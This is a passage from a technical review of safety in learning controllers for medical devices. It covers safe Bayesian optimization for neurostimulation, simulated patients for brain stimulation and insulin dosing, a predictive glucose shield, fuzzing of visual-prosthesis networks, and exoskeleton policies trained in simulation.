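*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice while they depend on *B*. Fiedler and colleagues propose LoSBO, whose safety instead depends on a maximum slope and a bound on measurement noise. If a patient reports 0.8 at 2 milliamperes, the rating is off by at most 0.1 and the slope is at most 0.2 per milliampere, the program allows settings up to 3 milliamperes. But LoSBO again relies on the slope, which caused the trouble in the earlier example, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that the maximum slope, or Lipschitz constant, is about as hard to estimate as *B*. Noise in pain ratings is also hard to bound, since a distracted patient can give almost any rating.

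Other researchers estimate *B* from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a bound that is too high makes the search over-cautious, while one that is too low may lead to unsafe trials. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* also estimates *B* and proves safety for the complete algorithm. Its estimate has to be deliberately high because the fitted curve's norm tends to be lower than the true curve's. Ratings alone can't rule out a sharp change between two tested settings, so any such estimate needs a further assumption about which curves are plausible.

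The rule also needs a measure of distance between settings. For current, this is the difference in milliamperes, but for electrode contacts the designer has to decide which ones count as close. Changing the direction of a brain stimulator's current can eliminate the therapeutic window, so two neighbouring contacts may have very different side effects. A program that treats them as close could wrongly take comfort at one as evidence of comfort at the other.

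A second assumption is that the patient's response doesn't drift. In the StageOpt paper, Sui and colleagues point out that their clinical use of the algorithm assumes that the patient's condition and response do not improve over time. Worsening is more dangerous, because the algorithm keeps only the overlap between each new confidence interval and the previous ones, so in StageOpt's proof the safe set can never shrink. Suppose the model put comfort at 3 milliamperes between 0.6 and 0.9 last week and now puts it between 0.4 and 0.7. The overlap is 0.6 to 0.7, so the algorithm still treats the setting as safe, although comfort may now be below the threshold of 0.5.

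Berkenkamp and colleagues' practical version uses only the latest interval, so it can withdraw a setting, though never one from the starting set. They also describe how to include an outside condition, called a context, in the model. For a brain stimulator, the context could be the time since the last dose of levodopa, so that the program can learn that a current is comfortable soon after a dose and uncomfortable later. But the proof requires at least one setting that the program can show to be safe in every context it meets. When there is none, the program has to stop and request input from an expert. Contexts also don't help with changes that nobody measures.

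The starting set must also be safe. Without a starting set, no setting meets the model's standard for being safe enough to try. A patient's existing clinical setting is a natural choice, and so is a very low current if a return of symptoms would not be dangerous. But a starting setting specified in volts may deliver more current if impedance has fallen, so a clinician should retest it at the beginning of each session.

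SafeOpt and StageOpt also assume that each trial leaves the body as it was, so comfort depends only on the current setting. This is plausible for a stimulator whose effects fade within seconds, if the program waits long enough between trials. The assumption is false for insulin, which accumulates from one dose to the next. When stimulation takes weeks to show a benefit, as in depression, each trial measuring that benefit would also take weeks, and the patient might change in the meantime.

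Finally, the program can reach a safe setting only if other safe settings connect it to the starting set. A patient might tolerate 20 and 130 pulses per second but have painful contractions at 60. A search that starts at 20 would stop before 60 and never find the region around 130. Stopping there does no direct harm, but the patient may miss the best treatment.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorems guarantee safety only for what the program measures. A patient can't feel slow tissue damage, so a program that monitors comfort still needs a separate limit on electrical charge.

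### Accepting a chance of harm

SafeOpt and StageOpt check candidate settings on a grid, which becomes impossible with many parameters. Ten values for each of ten parameters make ten billion combinations. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) tested SafeOpt on an artificial problem with 1,000 parameters, where SafeOpt never expanded beyond its starting points.

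Their own algorithm, HdSafeBO, first compresses the parameters into fewer variables while trying to preserve the distances between settings. It then searches only inside a box around the best safe setting so far. The box doubles in width after a run of successes and halves after a run of failures. An unsafe result counts as a failure even if the benefit was high. HdSafeBO also requires each trial to be safe with probability at least α, instead of aiming for the whole run to be safe.

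The program admits a setting if the prediction plus β standard deviations reaches the threshold. With a positive β, this is the optimistic end of the interval, whereas SafeOpt and StageOpt use the pessimistic end. Wei and colleagues prove that the probability of safety is at least α if

Φ(β) ≤ 1 − α,

where Φ(β) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below β. The table applies this to a comfort threshold of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

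| Required probability of safety, α | Largest permissible β | Lowest predicted comfort the program admits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | −1.64 | 0.66 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.023 | 2 | 0.30 |

β can be positive only if α is below one half. Above one half, β must be negative, and the program is back to using a pessimistic bound. Yet Wei and colleagues set β to 2 in all their experiments. By their proposition, this guarantees only that each setting has at least a 2.3% chance of being safe. In the example, the program would admit a setting with a predicted comfort of 0.4, although its chance of being comfortable is only about 16%.

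The results were much better than the guarantee. On artificial problems with 1,000 parameters, 81% of HdSafeBO's settings were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the competing algorithms, which were not designed to keep the search itself safe. But nearly one trial in five was still unsafe. In a test on a simulated hand, Wei and colleagues varied β from 0 to 16 and found similar performance, with safety perhaps slightly worse at higher values. This suggests that safety came mainly from the local search and the starting data, not from the proposition.

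A second theorem bounds the expected total violation, which is the sum of how far each unsafe trial falls below the threshold. The bound is proportional to 1 − α, so setting α to 0.023 lowers it by only about 2%. Ten trials that each miss the threshold by 0.01 also give the same total as one that misses it by 0.1, though for a patient the first might be ten barely noticeable twinges and the second a painful shock.

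HdSafeBO also refits its kernel after every round of trials. Berkenkamp and colleagues advise against this when safety depends on the intervals, because the program chooses its own data and the refitted intervals may no longer contain the true curve. They fix the kernel before the first trial and choose a short length scale when unsure.

Researchers have used both StageOpt and HdSafeBO to choose spinal stimulation for patients with paralysis, but they restricted HdSafeBO's search to clinically sensible settings. Wei and colleagues warn that HdSafeBO's optimism may cause more unsafe trials on a completely unexplored problem. The method is harder to justify when an unsafe trial could cause a seizure than when it would move a leg more than intended. A designer could instead require an α of 0.95 and accept the negative β, but about five in a hundred trials could still be unsafe.

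### Small effects and the pull towards the boundary

Safe trials are of little use if the program can't tell which setting works best. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge collected 42 studies of stimulation and drugs to see how large the effects within one person usually are, relative to the variation between measurements. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations, and about a third of the studies had effects below 0.2. Effects on physiological measurements were the largest, averaging 0.69, while effects on reaction times averaged 0.27. These averages are probably too high, because the researchers included only statistically significant results and took the largest effect when a study reported several for the same outcome.

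The simulated searches mentioned earlier covered amplitude and pulse duration in eight sessions of 150 trials each. The researchers compared five rules for choosing the next setting and scored each by the share of the best possible effect its final setting achieved. For effects above 0.3 standard deviations, all five scored over 80%. At 0.2, the best rule scored 70%. At 0.1, the best scored 22%, and only two of the five did better than random choice.

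A program that tests the most uncertain settings oversamples the boundary because of how a Gaussian process measures uncertainty. A setting in the middle of the permitted range has tested neighbours on all sides, but one on the boundary has them on only one side, so its uncertainty falls more slowly and the program keeps returning to it. The problem gets worse with more parameters and smoother responses.

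Dastin-van Rijn and Widge replaced the usual kernel with one that has no uncertainty at the edges of the range, so the program has nothing to learn there. That kernel only works for straight edges, so they also stretched the permitted region until its curved safety boundary lay along those edges. With both changes, the best score for an effect of 0.1 rose from 22% to 70%. The gain was greatest early in the search, when the best score across all effect sizes rose from 7% to 65%.

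Their test favoured these remedies because they designed the simulated responses to fall to zero at the safety boundary, as the new kernel assumes. If a patient's best setting lies on the boundary, the modified program can't find it. The remedies also require a known boundary, and they conflict with how SafeOpt and StageOpt search for one, which is to try expanders at the edge because the model is uncertain there. A possible compromise is to use StageOpt's separate stages, with an ordinary kernel to find the limit of comfort and then the boundary-avoiding one to look for benefit. This would keep most later trials away from settings where a small error in the limit could hurt the patient.

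## Tests in software: simulated patients and automated stress tests

The proofs in the last two sections hold only for bodies that meet their assumptions. Software tests let researchers see what happens when those assumptions fail, without risking an overdose in a real patient. Some tests run the controller on a simulated patient. Others leave out the patient and search automatically for inputs that make the controller break a command limit.

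### What the simulators include and leave out

Researchers who design learning brain stimulators often use a model of the basal ganglia and the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, use a version that simulates individual neurons in four regions. For each neuron, the program repeatedly calculates

capacitance × rate of change of voltage = net current entering the cell.

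The current comes through the neuron's own channels, from other neurons and from a background source. In the subthalamic nucleus, the stimulator adds more. Lowering the background current imitates the loss of dopamine in Parkinson's disease. Neurons in the pallidum then fire in bursts, and the thalamus fails to relay some signals. The program can count these failures, but no existing implant could measure them in a patient, so Gupta and colleagues' learner relies on beta activity.

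The stimulation enters these equations as a current per square centimetre of neuron membrane. The equations don't model the electrode, impedance, tissue damage, or the neighbouring fibres that make the face contract when stimulated. A setting that would cause painful cramps therefore gets the same score as a harmless one if both lower beta activity equally. Current per area of membrane also doesn't convert directly into milliamperes at an electrode contact, so a learner can stay within its range in the model without anyone knowing how much charge the same command would deliver in a patient.

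Simulators of diabetes include more of the body. The UVA–Padova family, named after the universities of Virginia and Padua, follows sugar from the stomach through the gut into the blood, and insulin from under the skin into the blood and liver. Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe their own version, which updates its equations every simulated minute. One equation gives the glucose that the liver releases:

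release = *k*₁ − *k*₂ × glucose − *k*₃ × insulin, but never less than zero.

A patient with a larger *k*₃ responds more strongly to a given dose. Insulin passes through two compartments under the skin before it reaches the blood, which reproduces the delay that makes repeated doses dangerous. The simulator also adds exercise, a daily rhythm, errors in counting carbohydrates, and a sensor that drifts and sometimes drops out.

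There are 30 simulated patients (10 children, 10 adolescents and 10 adults), so researchers can test a policy on patients it wasn't trained on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has accepted the original type 1 simulator for some tests of insulin controllers. Kwon and colleagues then altered it to make control harder, for example by doubling the speed at which carbohydrates are absorbed, and added a version for type 2 diabetes. The FDA's acceptance doesn't automatically cover these changes.

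Their list of additions doesn't include illness or a blocked infusion tube. Each simulated patient also keeps the same parameters throughout, apart from the daily rhythm and random fluctuations. A real child's insulin requirement can double within four years, and a week-long test on a fixed patient doesn't cover that change.

### Learning brain stimulators in the simulator

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* presents SEA-DBS, a controller that decides at each step whether to send a pulse. It explores by adding random noise to its preference between the two choices, and reduces the noise as training goes on. A second network learns to predict the reward, so the policy needs fewer trials. On a simulated brain, SEA-DBS learned faster than a standard reinforcement learner and suppressed beta activity more. It also kept working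 when the researchers stored its numbers at lower precision, as a small implant might require.

Its command limit is built into the choice the policy makes, which does not include the size of a pulse. The policy does determine how many pulses the brain receives, but the reward depends only on beta activity, not on the amount of stimulation. When beta activity is below a threshold of 0.35, the reward is the square of ten times the distance below it, so a reading of 0.15 earns 16 times as much as a reading of 0.30. This encourages the policy to keep sending pulses long after beta activity has fallen below the threshold.

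Gupta and colleagues use a simpler learner called a multi-armed bandit, which chooses from a fixed menu and doesn't model how its choices change the brain. Their version, T3P, has 31 settings. Thirty combine one of six frequencies, from 55 to 180 pulses per second, with one of five amplitudes, and the last is no stimulation. Every pulse lasts 150 microseconds in each direction, which balances the charge. The menu is a hard command limit because the program can't send anything else.

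T3P first applies every setting for one second and records the reward, which mostly reflects beta activity and also favours less stimulation. It then drops the six worst settings. For the next few rounds it usually repeats the best setting so far but sometimes picks another at random, with a probability that starts at 20% and falls by 2.5 percentage points each round. The whole search takes about 39 rounds. On small processors of a kind that might fit in an implant, it finished in 43 to 94 seconds.

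It almost always settled on 155 pulses per second at the lowest non-zero amplitude. By the model's measure, this used 37% less stimulation power than Carter and colleagues' deep reinforcement learner, and beta activity was also lower. These comparisons leave out the search itself. Beta activity was also 45% below that of the healthy simulated brain, and the model has no output to show whether a drop that far below normal is harmful.

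The opening round of trials makes T3P a poor fit for a patient whose limit is unknown. Every patient would receive the strongest amplitude at 180 pulses per second, however badly they had reacted to weaker settings a few seconds before. A clinician would first have to remove any setting that might cause side effects. The published algorithm also repeats this round each time it starts, and it is meant to restart after a set time or when beta activity changes. Gupta and colleagues write that others have found these ranges safe in living bodies, but the two studies they cite tested their learning algorithms on simulated brains.

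After 75 rounds, the simulated patient reported discomfort, the program removed the setting in use, and by round 111 it had settled on the second-best one. Removing a setting is easy with a bandit algorithm because each setting is a separate entry that a clinician can delete. But patients can complain only after they feel the stimulation, so this limits how long the discomfort lasts but doesn't prevent it.

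### Eight algorithms, each trained on one patient

In their diabetes study, Kwon and colleagues tested whether a policy that stays within its limits on one simulated patient also does so on others. Every five minutes the policy recommends a dose of insulin, a snack, both or neither, while the slow background infusion of insulin stays fixed. Its inputs are 14 numbers, including the sensor's glucose reading, the insulin still active from earlier doses and the time until the next meal, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity.

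The simulator limited every policy's commands. It blocked insulin when the sensor read below 70 milligrams per decilitre (3.9 millimoles per litre), required an hour between doses and allowed at most eight doses a day. The limits on glucose were much softer, because all eight algorithms limit only the expected cost. They differ mainly in how they update the policy. The cost combines low glucose, high glucose and rapid changes into one number, so a policy could offset more lows with fewer highs.

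The researchers trained separate policies for children, adolescents and adults for each of three forms of treatment: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. Each policy learned on a single simulated patient for five million steps, or more than 47 years of treatment. The researchers then tested it, without further training, on the nine other patients in the same age group for seven simulated days.

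The main measure is time in range, the percentage of time that glucose spends between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. A second measure, the risk index, is zero when glucose is about 112, 7.8 at 70 or 180, and 22 at 50 or 250. The table gives averages over all the groups.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
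|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PPO-Lagrangian, which raises and lowers the weight λ on cost during training, lost 10 percentage points, which means a patient would spend almost two and a half more hours a day outside the range. Six other algorithms lost between 8 and 13 points. PCPO did poorly on both the training patient and the new ones, so its failure began in training.

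Kwon and colleagues conclude that enforcing constraints during training has a structural weakness, but their results support a narrower claim. They argue that training on one patient forces a policy to learn general rules, but one patient gives it no information about how patients differ. Domain randomisation, which would have varied the patient's parameters during training, might have closed some of the gap, but the study didn't compare it with training on one patient. Some of the new patients may also be harder to treat. The researchers could have measured this by training a policy on each of the nine and testing it on that same patient.

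Even so, the study is a reason for caution about tuning a policy on one person and copying it to others. Good control on the first patient poorly predicted control on the next nine, although all ten followed the same equations.

### A shield that predicts glucose

To protect new patients, the researchers added a safety filter called a predictive shield. It takes the doses the policy is most likely to choose, pairs each with every possible snack, and predicts glucose over the next two hours for each pair. It flags a pair if predicted glucose falls below 80 milligrams per decilitre at any point, or rises above an upper threshold somewhat below 180. The shield also follows some fixed rules, such as pushing the policy towards a snack and away from insulin if glucose is already below 60.

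The predictions come from a set of neural networks, each of which produces a possible course of glucose. For each patient, the program looks for the weighted mixture of these courses that best fits the patient's recent readings. If *G* holds the networks' predictions and *y* the changes in glucose that actually followed, the program chooses the weights *w* that minimise

‖*Gw* − *y*‖² + λ‖*w*‖².

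Here λ discourages extreme weights and is unrelated to the λ on cost. The calculation is quick, so the program can adapt to a new patient without retraining any network.

Kwon and colleagues prove that the shield can limit the risk of low glucose. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction never exceeds true glucose by more than ε during the two hours. If the shield requires a predicted minimum of at least 70 + ε, then a dose that passes keeps true glucose at or above 70 with probability at least 1 − α. The proof subtracts the largest error, ε, from the lowest permitted prediction, which leaves 70. A threshold of 80 corresponds to an ε of 10.

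The shield helped most in type 2 diabetes with a pump, raising time in range by 14 percentage points for PPO-Lagrangian and 13.5 for CPO. In type 1 diabetes, six of the eight algorithms gained 3 to 8 points, while CUP and PCPO lost a fraction of a point. In the group without a pump, PPO-Lagrangian gained 4.5 points, but patients' glucose swung more widely. In a separate test across all three groups, average gains were smaller, at 5.6 points for PPO-Lagrangian and 3.5 for CPO. When patients in that test ignored half of the recommendations, most of the gain for these two policies remained.

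The researchers also tried a shield made only of simple rules. It blocks insulin when glucose is below 100 and falling, and forces a snack when glucose is below 70. The table shows the results for new patients with type 1 diabetes. A low event is glucose below 70, and a high event is glucose above 180.

| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low events | High events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% |
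| CPO | Simple rules | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Simple rules | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% |

The simple rules produced fewer low-glucose events, which can kill within hours, than the predictive shield in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and treatment. Kwon and colleagues nonetheless describe the rules as a failure because the rules often lowered time in range. A designer has to decide how many extra hours of high glucose to accept to avoid a low, and time in range hides this tradeoff because it counts high and low glucose the same way.

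The predictive shield also made the simulation 33 to 41 times slower. That matters little for a controller that decides every five minutes, but it could rule out the method for an implant that acts every two seconds.

### Gaps in the shield's protection

The theorem describes doses that pass the check, but a dose that fails can still reach the patient because the shield only makes it less likely. The shield adds a penalty of −5, −10 or −15 to the logarithm of a flagged dose's probability, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A penalty of −5 divides the probability by about 148 before rescaling. If the policy gives a flagged dose a probability of 99%, the patient still has a 40% chance of receiving it. With −15, the chance falls to about 3 in 100,000. A hard limit would require an infinite penalty, but the researchers chose the penalty for each algorithm based on performance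 in validation.

The shield doesn't predict the effects of doses outside the shortlist, so it can't penalise them, and penalising the shortlisted doses makes these unchecked doses more likely. Suppose the shortlisted doses have a combined probability of 97% and the shield flags them all. With a penalty of −5, the chance of an unchecked dose rises from 3% to 82%. A fixed rule reduces this danger by discouraging the larger doses while glucose is between 70 and 180, but it doesn't apply above 180.

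Kwon and colleagues also switched off the shield's predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small errors in that range made it recommend snack after snack. A patient at 75 and falling fast therefore gets no forecast when it would be most useful. The simulator partly covers this gap by blocking insulin below 70, and the fixed rule helps by discouraging larger doses above 70. Anyone who moved the shield to a real pump would have to build the block into the pump.

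The theorem's main assumption, that errors rarely exceed 10 milligrams per decilitre, doesn't fit the researchers' measurements. They set this margin at roughly twice the predictor's typical error in its main test, where the average error was 2.8. Average errors were much larger for new patients, even after the predictor adapted to each one.

| Average error on new patients (mg/dL) | Children | Adolescents | Adults |
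|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 30.0 | 16.3 | 12.8 |
| Type 2 with pump | 20.0 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Type 2 without pump | 19.1 | 8.6 | 8.4 |

In five of the nine groups, the average error is larger than the margin. These figures count errors in both directions, and only overestimates let a dangerous dose through. But if the errors for children with type 1 diabetes followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the prediction would have about a 40% chance of being more than 10 too high at any given moment. The theorem requires the prediction to stay within the margin for two hours, which is harder. Adapting to the patient cut the average error by only 1% to 10%.

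Even with an accurate predictor, the theorem limits only the probability that a dose is both unsafe and permitted. The share of permitted doses that are unsafe can be much higher, and it rises as the policy proposes a larger proportion of unsafe doses. Suppose a policy proposes 100 doses, of which 90 are unsafe, and the shield permits 5% of the unsafe ones. It then permits about four or five unsafe doses. If it also permits all ten safe doses, nearly a third of the permitted doses are unsafe.

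The researchers trained the predictor on data from the same simulator they used to test it, so its errors on a real person could be even larger. Kwon and colleagues say that unannounced meals and acute stress could make the forecasts wrong, and they call for tests on real patient data before anyone uses the shield.

### Searching for forbidden commands

Testing whether a policy ever breaks a command limit doesn't require a simulated patient. Downing and colleagues adapted fuzzing, which software engineers use to make programs crash by feeding them many altered inputs, to test neural networks for visual prostheses. These prostheses turn camera images into electrical pulses so that a blind person sees patterns of light.

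The designers trained these networks without reinforcement learning, by minimising the difference between a target image and the image a simulated user would see, in some cases with feedback from people. But the fuzzer uses only inputs and outputs, so it could test a policy learned by reinforcement learning in the same way.

The retinal network sets the frequency, duration and amplitude of the pulses on each of 225 electrodes. The cortical network sets only the amplitude, on 60 electrodes. The researchers checked four constraints, where *f* is the frequency in pulses per second, *p* the duration of one phase in milliseconds and *a* the amplitude.

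| Constraint | Condition | Retinal limit | Cortical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pulse fits into its period | 2*p* ≤ 1000/*f* | Set by *f* | Always met |
| Charge per phase | *p* × *a* ≤ limit | 0.628 µC | 0.0204 µC |
| Total current | Sum of all *a* ≤ limit | 6 mA | 3.6 mA |
| Active electrodes | Number with *a* > 0 ≤ limit | 100 | 30 |

The first constraint rules out pulses that are too long for their frequency. At 200 pulses per second, each pulse has 5 milliseconds. Two phases of 3 milliseconds would need 6, so no device could send them as commanded. What the patient receives would then depend on how the hardware handles the conflict.

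The fuzzer uses limits taken from published work, device specifications and clinicians' advice, and does not check whether they are safe. The cortical limit of 20.4 nanocoulombs is five times the threshold for tissue damage that Li and colleagues cite for the smallest electrodes. A network could pass every test and still damage tissue if the limit is too high.

The search starts with a few ordinary images. The program picks one, favouring those it has used less often, and makes ten altered copies by shifting, rotating, stretching, blurring or brightening it, or by adding noise. It passes each copy through the network and records any broken constraint. It keeps a copy for further changes if the result is new in some way.

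The definition of "new" strongly affects what the search finds. Downing and colleagues compared 11 strategies with the same running time, and two measures of newness gave the best combination of many violations and varied ones. The first divides the ratio of each quantity to its limit into bins. If an electrode has so far reached between 80% and 90% of its charge limit and an altered image takes it to 95%, that image fills a new bin and becomes a starting point for others, so the search can move towards the limit and past it. The second fills bins for the outputs themselves, which favours variety whether or not a limit is near. Measures that count how many of the network's internal units have been active, a common approach in tests of image classifiers, did less well.

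A simple count of violations would have favoured a worse strategy. One method found the image with the most violations and made thousands of slight variations on it. It recorded more violations than any other method, but nearly all of them were the same failure.

The clearest success was with the retinal network, where the fuzzer found impossible pulses that none of 10,000 ordinary test images had triggered. Testing 10,000 images without a failure rules out only failure rates above about 0.03%. If the prosthesis processed one image per second, a network failing at that rate would produce an impossible pulse about once an hour.

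The fuzzer searches specifically for images that cause violations, so the number it finds does not show how often violations would occur in everyday use. Finding none does not prove that no such image exists, because for a network with 675 outputs, like the retinal one, a search can try only a tiny fraction of what a camera might see. Fuzzing can expose a faulty network, but only a filter that checks every command can guarantee that the limit is kept.

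### Penalties, clipping and hidden faults

Downing and colleagues also used the fuzzer to compare ways of making a network safer. They trained some versions of the retinal network with a penalty for long pulses, high frequencies or both, and gave another version a hard ceiling on frequency. The image error in the table measures how much the simulated user's view differs from the target image, so lower is better.

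| Safety measure | Image error | Effect on violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | – |
| Penalty on duration | 0.0703 | Fewer charge violations, more total-current violations |
| Penalty on frequency | 0.0537 | Fewer violations overall |
| Both penalties | 0.0592 | Fewer impossible pulses, more charge violations |
| Hard ceiling on frequency | 0.0628 | Largest fall in impossible pulses |

Penalties shifted some of the danger from one limit to another. A network that loses points for long pulses can raise the amplitude to keep the image bright, and the total current from many electrodes then becomes too high. The hard ceiling avoided most impossible pulses with almost no loss of image quality, while the penalty on frequency improved both safety and the image.

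Capping frequency alone doesn't rule out impossible pulses, because whether a pulse fits also depends on its duration. With a ceiling of 100 pulses per second, every pulse is guaranteed to fit only if each phase lasts at most 5 milliseconds. The designer would have to cap both frequency and phase duration, or calculate the longest permissible phase from the frequency the network has chosen.

A built-in ceiling also has to be set no higher than the safety limit. The cortical network cannot exceed 21.76 nanocoulombs on any electrode, but the limit in the test was 20.4. When an electrode exceeded the limit, its charge was usually at or near the network's maximum, about 7% above the limit. Lowering the ceiling would have prevented all of these violations.

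Manufacturers often leave such corrections to the device's firmware, which clips, rescales or drops unsafe pulses before they reach the electrodes. Downing and colleagues accept that this prevents immediate harm but object that it hides whether the network was behaving safely, so its developers have no reason to improve it. The corrections can also spoil the treatment. If a network outputs 8 milliamperes in total and the firmware scales every electrode down to meet the limit of 6, each receives a quarter less current than the network specified. Faint parts of the image might disappear, and the patient could not tell why.

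This is a reason for a device to keep clipping commands but log each one it changes. Its maker could also run the fuzzer on the network with and without the firmware. Violations without the firmware point to faults in the network, while any violation with it points to a fault in the firmware itself, which is the last line of protection.

The method needs more work before it can test a policy that acts over time. Downing and colleagues checked one image at a time and note that the alterations may have to change when the danger comes from a sequence of pulses. An insulin policy can break a body-state limit with a series of doses that are each permissible. To find such a series, a fuzzer would have to alter a whole day of meals, exercise and sensor errors, and would need a simulated patient to supply the glucose readings that follow each dose.

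## Exoskeleton policies trained in simulation and worn by people

The learning stimulators and insulin policies in the last section ran only on simulated patients. Researchers have also trained exoskeleton policies on simulated bodies, but then put the devices on people. The policy explores only in simulation, where it can make a simulated person fall thousands of times, and it stops learning before anyone wears the device. The main remaining protection is a limit on the torque it can command.

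The usual starting point is *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). Its hip exoskeleton weighed 3.2 kilograms and had a peak torque of 18 newton-metres, according to *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026). People walking at 1.25 metres per second used 24.3% less energy with the exoskeleton than without any device. Xianlian Zhou worked on both studies and on two others described here, so their results are not fully independent.

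### Training a simulated wearer and a simulated device

Yuan and colleagues trained two policies in four stages. One policy activates the 26 muscles of a simulated body, and the other sets the torque of two hip motors. In the first stage, the body learns to walk. Its reward favours a speed of 1.25 metres per second and joint angles close to a reference gait, and penalises muscle activity. In the second stage, the researchers attach the exoskeleton with its motors off, so the body learns to carry the extra mass.

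The exoskeleton policy starts learning in the third stage. The researchers freeze the walking policy and limit the torque to 6 newton-metres, so that early mistakes disturb the gait less. In the fourth stage they raise the limit to 25 and train both policies together, because a real wearer also changes how they walk when a motor pushes on their hips. All four stages took about 550 million time steps. At 50 time steps a second, that is four months of walking, including about 16 days in which the exoskeleton policy was exploring, which is too much trial and error for a person wearing the device.

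The exoskeleton policy receives 18 numbers: the last three readings of the angle and speed of each hip, and its own last three torque commands for each side. Its output for each hip, *u*, is a fraction of the torque limit between −1 and 1. Let ω be the hip's rotation speed, on a scale where 1 stands for 2 radians per second or more. The core of the reward in the fourth stage is

0.3*u*ω − 0.15*u*² − 2 × max(0, |*u*| − 0.8)².

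The first term rewards torque in the direction the hip is already moving, the second penalises large torques, and the third penalises torques above 80% of the limit. When ω is 1, the sum of the first two terms is highest at full torque, but adding the third lowers the best value to 0.81. Other terms penalise hip muscle activity and sudden changes in torque. In simulation the trained policy peaked at 0.83, which suggests that the third term, a soft limit below the hard one, largely sets the peak.

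### Which differences the simulator covers

The studies mostly vary how the simulated person walks, although domain randomisation could also expose the policy to many bodies and devices. In *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation*, Park, Song and Kang (2026) used speeds from 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second and slopes from 5 degrees downhill to 5 degrees uphill. The program chose a slope more often after the simulated person fell on it. In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) varied the speed from 0.5 to 1.7 metres per second and also had the simulated person speed up and slow down. Yuan and colleagues trained at one speed on level ground.

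Two other studies varied the body or the device. *Exoskeleton Control through Learning to Reduce Biological Joint Moments in Simulations* (You and Zhou, 2026) trained its policy on simulated people 1.55 to 1.94 metres tall and weighing 54 to 97 kilograms. *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance* (Luo, Adamovich and colleagues, 2021) varied the exoskeleton's dynamics and applied random forces to it, including large ones like those a wearer might exert. Neither study tested its policy on a person. The three policies that people did wear were apparently not trained on bodies of different sizes, so they depended on adjustments at the hardware stage.

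### Moving the policy to a real device

A simulator can give a policy measurements that no wearable sensor provides, such as the force in each muscle. Park and colleagues therefore used distillation, training a second network to copy their policy's torques using only a gyroscope on the thigh. The copy was close in simulation, but the simulated gyroscope readings matched real ones poorly. Compared with readings from a person walking at the same speed, the best axis had a correlation of only 0.55, and the other two had negative correlations. Yuan and colleagues avoided distillation by giving their policy only inputs that motion sensors on the pelvis and thighs can supply.

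For the tests on people, Yuan and colleagues set the torque limit to 15 newton-metres, although the motors could deliver 25. The limit multiplies the policy's output, which peaked at about 0.8, so wearers received peaks of about 12 newton-metres. Lowering the limit shrinks the whole torque curve and keeps its timing, whereas clipping would have flattened the peaks. Scaling also avoids the problems that clipping can cause during training. But the simulated wearer had adapted to peaks of about 21 newton-metres, so the simulation did not predict how people would respond to the lower torque.

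Park and colleagues multiplied the torque by the wearer's body mass divided by 74.5 kilograms, the mass of the simulated person. Their training limit of 12 newton-metres therefore becomes 14.5 for someone who weighs 90 kilograms, unless the software caps the result again. The device also limited the change in torque at each step to 0.5, but the paper gives no unit. At 100 steps a second, the torque could rise from zero to 12 newton-metres in 0.24 seconds if the limit is in newton-metres, but in 0.02 seconds if it is a fraction of full torque, in which case the limit would give the wearer little protection.

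Yuan and colleagues also had an operator watching with an emergency stop. Switching the device off is suitable for a light hip device whose motors turn freely when off, because a healthy wearer can keep walking. It is not suitable for a device that holds up a paralysed person.

Exploration usually ends before a person puts the device on, but Li and colleagues continued part of it on the wearer. They fixed the policy's timing and tuned the strength of its torque for each person, separately for bending and straightening the hip. The wearer walked for 30 seconds with each of two settings, then said which they preferred. A Gaussian process used the answers to choose the next comparison, pairing the best setting so far with one that was either promising or uncertain. It had no safety threshold like SafeOpt's, so safety depended on the permitted range of settings, which the paper does not give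 in newton-metres. Each person made 30 comparisons, which took half an hour of walking. Other researchers have tuned prosthetic knees on their wearers in a similar way.

### Results on healthy adults

Yuan and colleagues tested their policy on eight healthy adults, aged 18 to 44, without adjusting it for any of them. They estimated energy use from the wearer's breathing and subtracted the amount used while standing. Walking in the 5.94-kilogram device with its motors off used 13.1% more energy than walking without it. Turning on the assistance lowered energy use by 19.7% from that level, to 9.1% below walking without the device. The table gives the results for each person; the torque per kilogram and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

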